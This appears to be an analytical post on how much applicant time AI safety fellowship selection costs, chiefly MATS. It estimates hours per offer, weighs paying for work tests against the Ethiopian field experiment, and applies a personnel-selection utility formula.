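Even a weak test can be worth setting if it takes little time and effort. Most of that time and effort comes from the applicants, and a programme can easily overlook it because most of them don't get a place.

### Hours per offer

A simple measure of the burden on applicants is the hours they spend on a task divided by the number of offers. For the take-home set by the Anthropic and OpenAI stream, MATS reports 87 completed attempts of five hours each and 6 offers. That is 435 hours, or 72.5 per offer. The total excludes time spent by anyone who started but gave up. The stream sent the task to at most about 112 people, so up to about 25 of them, or 22%, did not finish it.

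Nanda's announcements give the number of places but not the number of applicants. If 200 people each spent 12 hours on his task, they would spend 2,400 hours in total, which is 75 hours for each of the 32 places in the online phase, or 300 for each of the 8 final places. In their MATS retrospective on an earlier round, Winter 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Nanda's task then took about 10 hours, so his applicants spent somewhere between 30 and 385 hours in total for each final place in his stream.

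Tests are only part of an application, so the table estimates the total hours applicants spend in a whole MATS round. The numbers of people come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which covers Summer 2026. The hours are one applicant's estimate of what a similar applicant needs, from *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a post by someone who joined OpenAI's stream for Autumn 2026. The stages follow the Winter 2027 order, in which empirical applicants take the tests before they write to streams.

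| Stage | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 2,203 | 2 | 4,406 |
| Standardised tests (empirical track) | 1,592 | 4 | 6,368 |
| Answers to streams' questions | 804 | 12 | 9,648 |
| Preparing for interviews | 519 | 6 | 3,114 |
| All stages | | | 23,536 |

With 126 offers, this comes to about 187 hours per offer, and applicants who get no offer do about 87% of the work. The figures mix three rounds and rely on one person's estimates of how long things take, so the true total could easily be a third higher or lower. They also leave out any work tests that mentors set themselves.

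Written answers to streams take up 41% of applicants' hours and standardised tests 27%, so a programme that wants to save them time should look at the written answers first. MATS may see this differently, since its *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* names the extra load on reviewers as the main downside of letting people apply to many streams.

### What applicants report

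The Autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours applying. They spent 20 to 25 of those hours writing about 4,500 words in answer to 14 questions from nine streams, eight of which rejected them, and about 10 more preparing for a single 25-minute interview. They now advise applying to three to five streams. Applicants had about a week to complete both the tests and the stream questions, and this applicant was also doing a software internship.

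They also give a rare comparison of stated and actual hours. MATS told applicants that a strong response typically takes 45 to 90 minutes. The author estimates their own time at closer to 120 minutes, though their totals work out to 86 to 107 minutes per question, so MATS's range was a little low for them. The author was new to AI safety and spent much of the time thinking up research proposals, so a stated time based on people already in the field will probably be too short for newcomers.

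In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the program's sixth cohort, in 2024, reports logging 31 hours applying. They interviewed with twelve mentors, an unusually large number, and nine of those interviews fell in one week. Five mentors accepted them, but they took another opportunity.

Many people apply to several programmes in a season. Suppose someone gets as far as the stream questions at MATS (18 hours by the estimates in the table), does Nanda's task with its summary (14 hours) and applies to two other programmes that take 5 hours each. That is 42 hours, more than a full working week, before any interviews.

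The best-known account of a longer search is *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a 2019 post by a medical graduate. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has funded much of AI safety. The graduate applied for 20 positions in a year, mostly in research, grant-making and operations, and got no offers. The hours they list add up to 298, about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, not counting the time spent finding openings. Employers paid them for tests or trials in 4 of the 20 applications.

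The largest item on the list was 50 hours spent applying to the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. The programme rejected the author after a second work test. A commenter who had tracked their own time reported spending 30 hours on the same application and was offered a place. The author spent 22 hours on Open Philanthropy's test, and the commenter spent 16. Two people prove little, but the differences show why applicants can't rely on a single stated figure to know how long a task will take them.

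How applicants feel is harder to measure. *Thank You For Your Time* (2024) surveyed 91 people looking for jobs in effective altruism and interviewed 19 of them. Of the 84 who described their feelings about the search, 89% mentioned negative ones such as stress or hopelessness. The survey has no comparison group, and job seekers in other fields might answer similarly.

The interviews are more useful because people said what bothered them. Many had spent hours on a test or trial and never learned why they were rejected. Some could not take the time away from work or family to continue.

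Some applicants like work tests. In *Reflections on some experiences in EA*, NatKiilu (2024), a young woman at the start of her career in Africa, says she enjoys them and praises the organisations that pay for them. She finds questions about her motivation and proudest achievements much harder to answer. Replacing the test with a longer form would make the application worse for someone like her.

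### Who pays for short tests

Among the fellowships compared at the start, only GovAI says it pays for a test. Among employers, Epoch AI pays for its take-home, METR promised in 2024 to pay for tests of two hours or more, and Open Philanthropy paid for all its remote tests in 2018.

The MATS stipend of $19,200 is $40 an hour if the programme lasts 12 full-time weeks. At that rate, paying everyone who finished the Anthropic and OpenAI take-home would have cost $17,400, or $2,900 per offer. Paying all 1,592 people in the table for a four-hour test would cost about $255,000, or $2,000 per offer. The total is a lot of money to find at once, but the cost per offer is less than 5% of what MATS spends on each fellow's stipend and computing.

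### An experiment on paying applicants

No AI safety programme seems to have tested whether payment changes who applies. The closest evidence comes from a field experiment in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, by Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*. An employer there advertised clerical jobs for 16 weeks. As J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes, the researchers randomly divided the 4,689 people who phoned to ask about the jobs into three equal groups:

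- The comparison group heard that the job paid 1,600 birr a month, about $74.
- The incentive group heard the same wage, plus an offer of 100 birr (about $4.50) for completing the testing session.
- The high-wage group heard that the job paid 3,200 birr and got no incentive.

In the comparison group, 41% went on to apply. The small payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage by 18.7. Over one month of employment, the higher wage cost 16 times as much as the payment.

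The payment also raised the average cognitive test score of the people who applied, and their average grades by 0.1 standard deviations. The improvement came mainly from women, unemployed people and those with less experience. The payment did not harm applicants' search for other work, whereas people in the high-wage group got fewer interviews and offers elsewhere, possibly because they had used up their money on this application.

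Abebe and colleagues estimate that applying is expensive for jobseekers, especially able ones. They attribute the higher cost for able people to dynamic selection, meaning roughly that able people who can apply cheaply find work and stop looking, so the able people still looking tend to have high costs. The 2018 seminar abstract put the average cost of an application at 9–13% of a month's wage (Toulouse School of Economics, 2018). The payment was about 6% of a month's wage, which covered roughly half to two thirds of that cost.

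Employers rarely pay applicants, and Caria suggests on a World Bank blog that this is partly because they underestimate the benefit. When the researchers asked managers to predict the scores of the applicants who had been offered the payment, 66% guessed too low.

These results may not carry over to fellowships. The Ethiopian jobseekers had to pay for transport on very low incomes, while most fellowship applicants take the test at home and are mainly short of time. The payment was also large relative to the job's pay. The same share of a MATS stipend would be about $430, compared with $160 for a four-hour test paid at $40 an hour. But the people the payment attracted, such as those without work or much experience, are the ones who find it hardest to do unpaid tests, and fellowships say they want to reach people other employers overlook.

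### What puts people off

There is less evidence on the length of tests. One contributor to *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, an online question session, had 15 years of experience and had already done about four work tests. They said a seven-hour test greatly reduced their motivation to apply for a job they were excited about, even though the test was paid. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post dropped out of two processes at the final test or trial, after spending 6 hours on one and 15 on the other.

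MATS knows that a demanding application may discourage some promising people. Rocket and colleagues accept this for two reasons. They think most of the programme's impact comes from a few exceptional fellows, and mentors' time is so scarce that they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They add that past applicants and fellows often found the selection problems fun and useful, though this feedback leaves out people whom the problems deterred from applying.

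The same problem affects their evidence on pay. In a survey, MATS alumni said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have done so for nothing. As Rocket and colleagues acknowledge, we can learn little from this about people who couldn't afford to apply.

### Paying everyone, paying late or asking for less

The main reason to pay everyone who takes a test is to widen access. People with savings or flexible jobs can do unpaid tests, but others may have to give up wages or time for childcare. Payment also gives the programme a reason to keep the test short, because it pays for every extra hour. If MATS is right that the quality of its applicant pool limits its cohorts more than its scoring rubric does, spending money on widening the pool could do more good than spending it on a better test.

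The main argument against paying for a large early test is that most of the money would go to people with little chance of a place, who would gain more from not having to take the test. Someone with no interest in the fellowship could also have an AI model do the test and collect $160.

Paying only at late stages avoids most of this, because the programme pays only a few people, whom it has already screened, for the longest tests. METR's two-hour threshold is another way to decide which tests to pay for, and it is easier to explain to applicants. Under either rule, a person can still do several hours of unpaid work at each of five programmes and never reach a paid stage.

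Shortening the test helps applicants whom payment can't help, including those whose visas bar paid work and those with no free evenings, but it makes the score less accurate. Suppose a four-hour test has a reliability of .80 and a validity of .33. If both halves measure the same thing, a two-hour version has a reliability of .80 ÷ (2 − .80), or .67, and a validity of .33 × √(.67 ÷ .80), or .30. That loss is small, but it would be much larger for an open research task, because nobody can choose a question, run an experiment and recover from a failure in half the hours.

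The most defensible policy seems to be a short unpaid test early on, then a flat fee for any task longer than two hours. A flat fee, like the one in Addis Ababa, is simpler than an hourly rate because nobody has to check how long applicants took.

### The utility formula

Personnel psychologists use a standard formula to decide whether a better selection method is worth its cost:

gain = places × added validity × mean standard score of those chosen × value of one standard deviation of performance − costs

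The mean standard score is how many standard deviations above the average applicant the chosen people scored, on average. The last value is how much more the output of a worker one standard deviation above average is worth than an average worker's. Schmidt and Hunter put it at at least 40% of the job's average salary.

Suppose 600 people take a four-hour test for 120 places. Suppose also that the test adds .06 to the validity of the programme's other information about applicants, which is the figure from the research on work samples and reasoning tests. The top fifth of applicants have a mean standard score of 1.40, so the fellows perform .06 × 1.40, or .084, standard deviations better on average than they would if the programme selected without the test. Applicants spend 2,400 hours on the test, or 20 hours per place.

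Forty per cent of the MATS stipend is $7,680, so the gain is worth about $77,000 over the fellowship. At $40 an hour, the applicants' time is worth $96,000, so on these figures the test costs more than it produces.

Suppose the programme ranks all 600 applicants on the information it already has and tests only the top 250. The table assumes that this information alone has a validity of .31, that adding the test raises it to .37, and that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

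| People tested | Applicant hours per place | Gain per fellow (standard deviations) | Value of the gain | Value of applicants' time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 20 | .084 | $77,000 | $96,000 | −$19,000 |
| Best 250 | 8.3 | .078 | $72,000 | $40,000 | +$32,000 |
| Best 150 | 5 | .045 | $41,000 | $24,000 | +$17,000 |

Testing 250 people instead of 600 keeps more than 90% of the gain and saves 1,400 hours. The 350 people left out were so low in the first ranking that few would have won a place even with a good test score. Testing only 150 loses nearly half the gain, because the programme then has to accept four out of five of the people it tests.

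The table doesn't include the time spent marking. If a researcher spent 20 minutes on each submission, marking would take 200 hours if everyone were tested and about 83 hours if 250 people were, which strengthens the case for testing fewer.

The dollar value of performance is the least well-supported number in the calculation. The 40% figure comes from ordinary jobs and is a minimum. A fellow's research may be worth far more than the stipend, and the benefit of choosing better people can last well beyond 12 weeks. If a standard deviation of performance were worth 40% of the stipend and computing together ($17,280), testing all 600 would also produce a net gain, though a smaller one than testing 250. Testing everyone would be the best choice only if a standard deviation were worth at least about $75,000 per fellow.

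Someone who shares MATS's view that a few exceptional people produce most of the impact might accept a figure that high if the test could distinguish exceptional applicants from good ones. But MATS concluded from its own analysis that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

The result also depends on how much validity the test adds to the rest of the application. With 250 people tested, a four-hour test breaks even at an added validity of about .03, and a 90-minute test at a little over .01. MATS's coding scores may have had a validity of only .03 to .11 among all applicants, before subtracting what the rest of the application already showed. A 90-minute coding test for people who have passed an earlier screen might therefore be barely worth it, while a four-hour test with the same validity probably would not be.

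A test with a positive total can still be unfair, because the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The programme gets better fellows, while the applicants, most of whom it rejects, put in the hours. Paying applicants for the test moves the cost to the programme.

Paying applicants could also help the programme choose better fellows. If payment raised the number of applicants by 28%, as it did in Addis Ababa, a pool of 600 would grow to 768. With a combined validity of .37 and new applicants as good as the old ones, the average fellow would perform about .05 standard deviations better, more than half the gain from the test itself.

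### Making the same test cheaper

Programmes can cut the cost to applicants without giving up the test.

**Testing later.** *On failing to get EA jobs* argues that a programme that plans to pass 10% of its applicants to the next round shouldn't give the other 90% an hours-long test first. In Winter 2023–24, MATS could only afford CodeSignal tests for 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors read the applications and decided who would take one. This took mentors time, and MATS planned to test applicants much more widely in the next round. A quick automatic screen would now do much of that reading, but it would make some errors.

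**Asking for less.** Halving the four-hour test for 250 people would save $20,000 of applicants' time but lower the added validity from about .06 to .05. At the minimum value of performance, that loses about $14,000 of the gain, but if a fellow's work is worth twice the minimum, the longer test is better. A limit of five streams would have saved the Autumn 2026 applicant roughly 10 hours of written answers. Another suggestion, from the interviews in *Thank You For Your Time*, is to close a post after the first 100 applications. That would save many hours, but it favours people free to apply the day the post opens.

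**Sharing scores.** The applicant to MATS's sixth cohort had recently taken CodeSignal's test for Anthropic and submitted that score. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of the Summer 2026 pool, had applied before. If they reached a four-hour test at the same rate as everyone else, letting them reuse a recent score would save about 1,600 hours. MATS already lets people who applied earlier in 2026 pre-fill the form. Returning applicants who have spent the year learning will want to retake the test, so reuse should be optional.

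Interviewees in *Thank You For Your Time* said they mostly got compliments, even when they asked for feedback. They couldn't tell whether one weakness had caused all their rejections or whether each had a different cause. Their marks on a rubric would have shown them which, and could keep a rejected applicant from repeating the same mistake in later applications.

**Applicants can reuse some of their work.** The commenter who tracked their time spent 44 hours on one application because they wrote a new work sample that nobody had asked for. They thought someone with a sample ready could have applied in one to five hours. A take-home task can give applicants such a sample if the programme lets them publish what they wrote and, as Nanda does, accepts existing work. This works best for open tasks, because applicants in the next round could read published answers to a fixed question.
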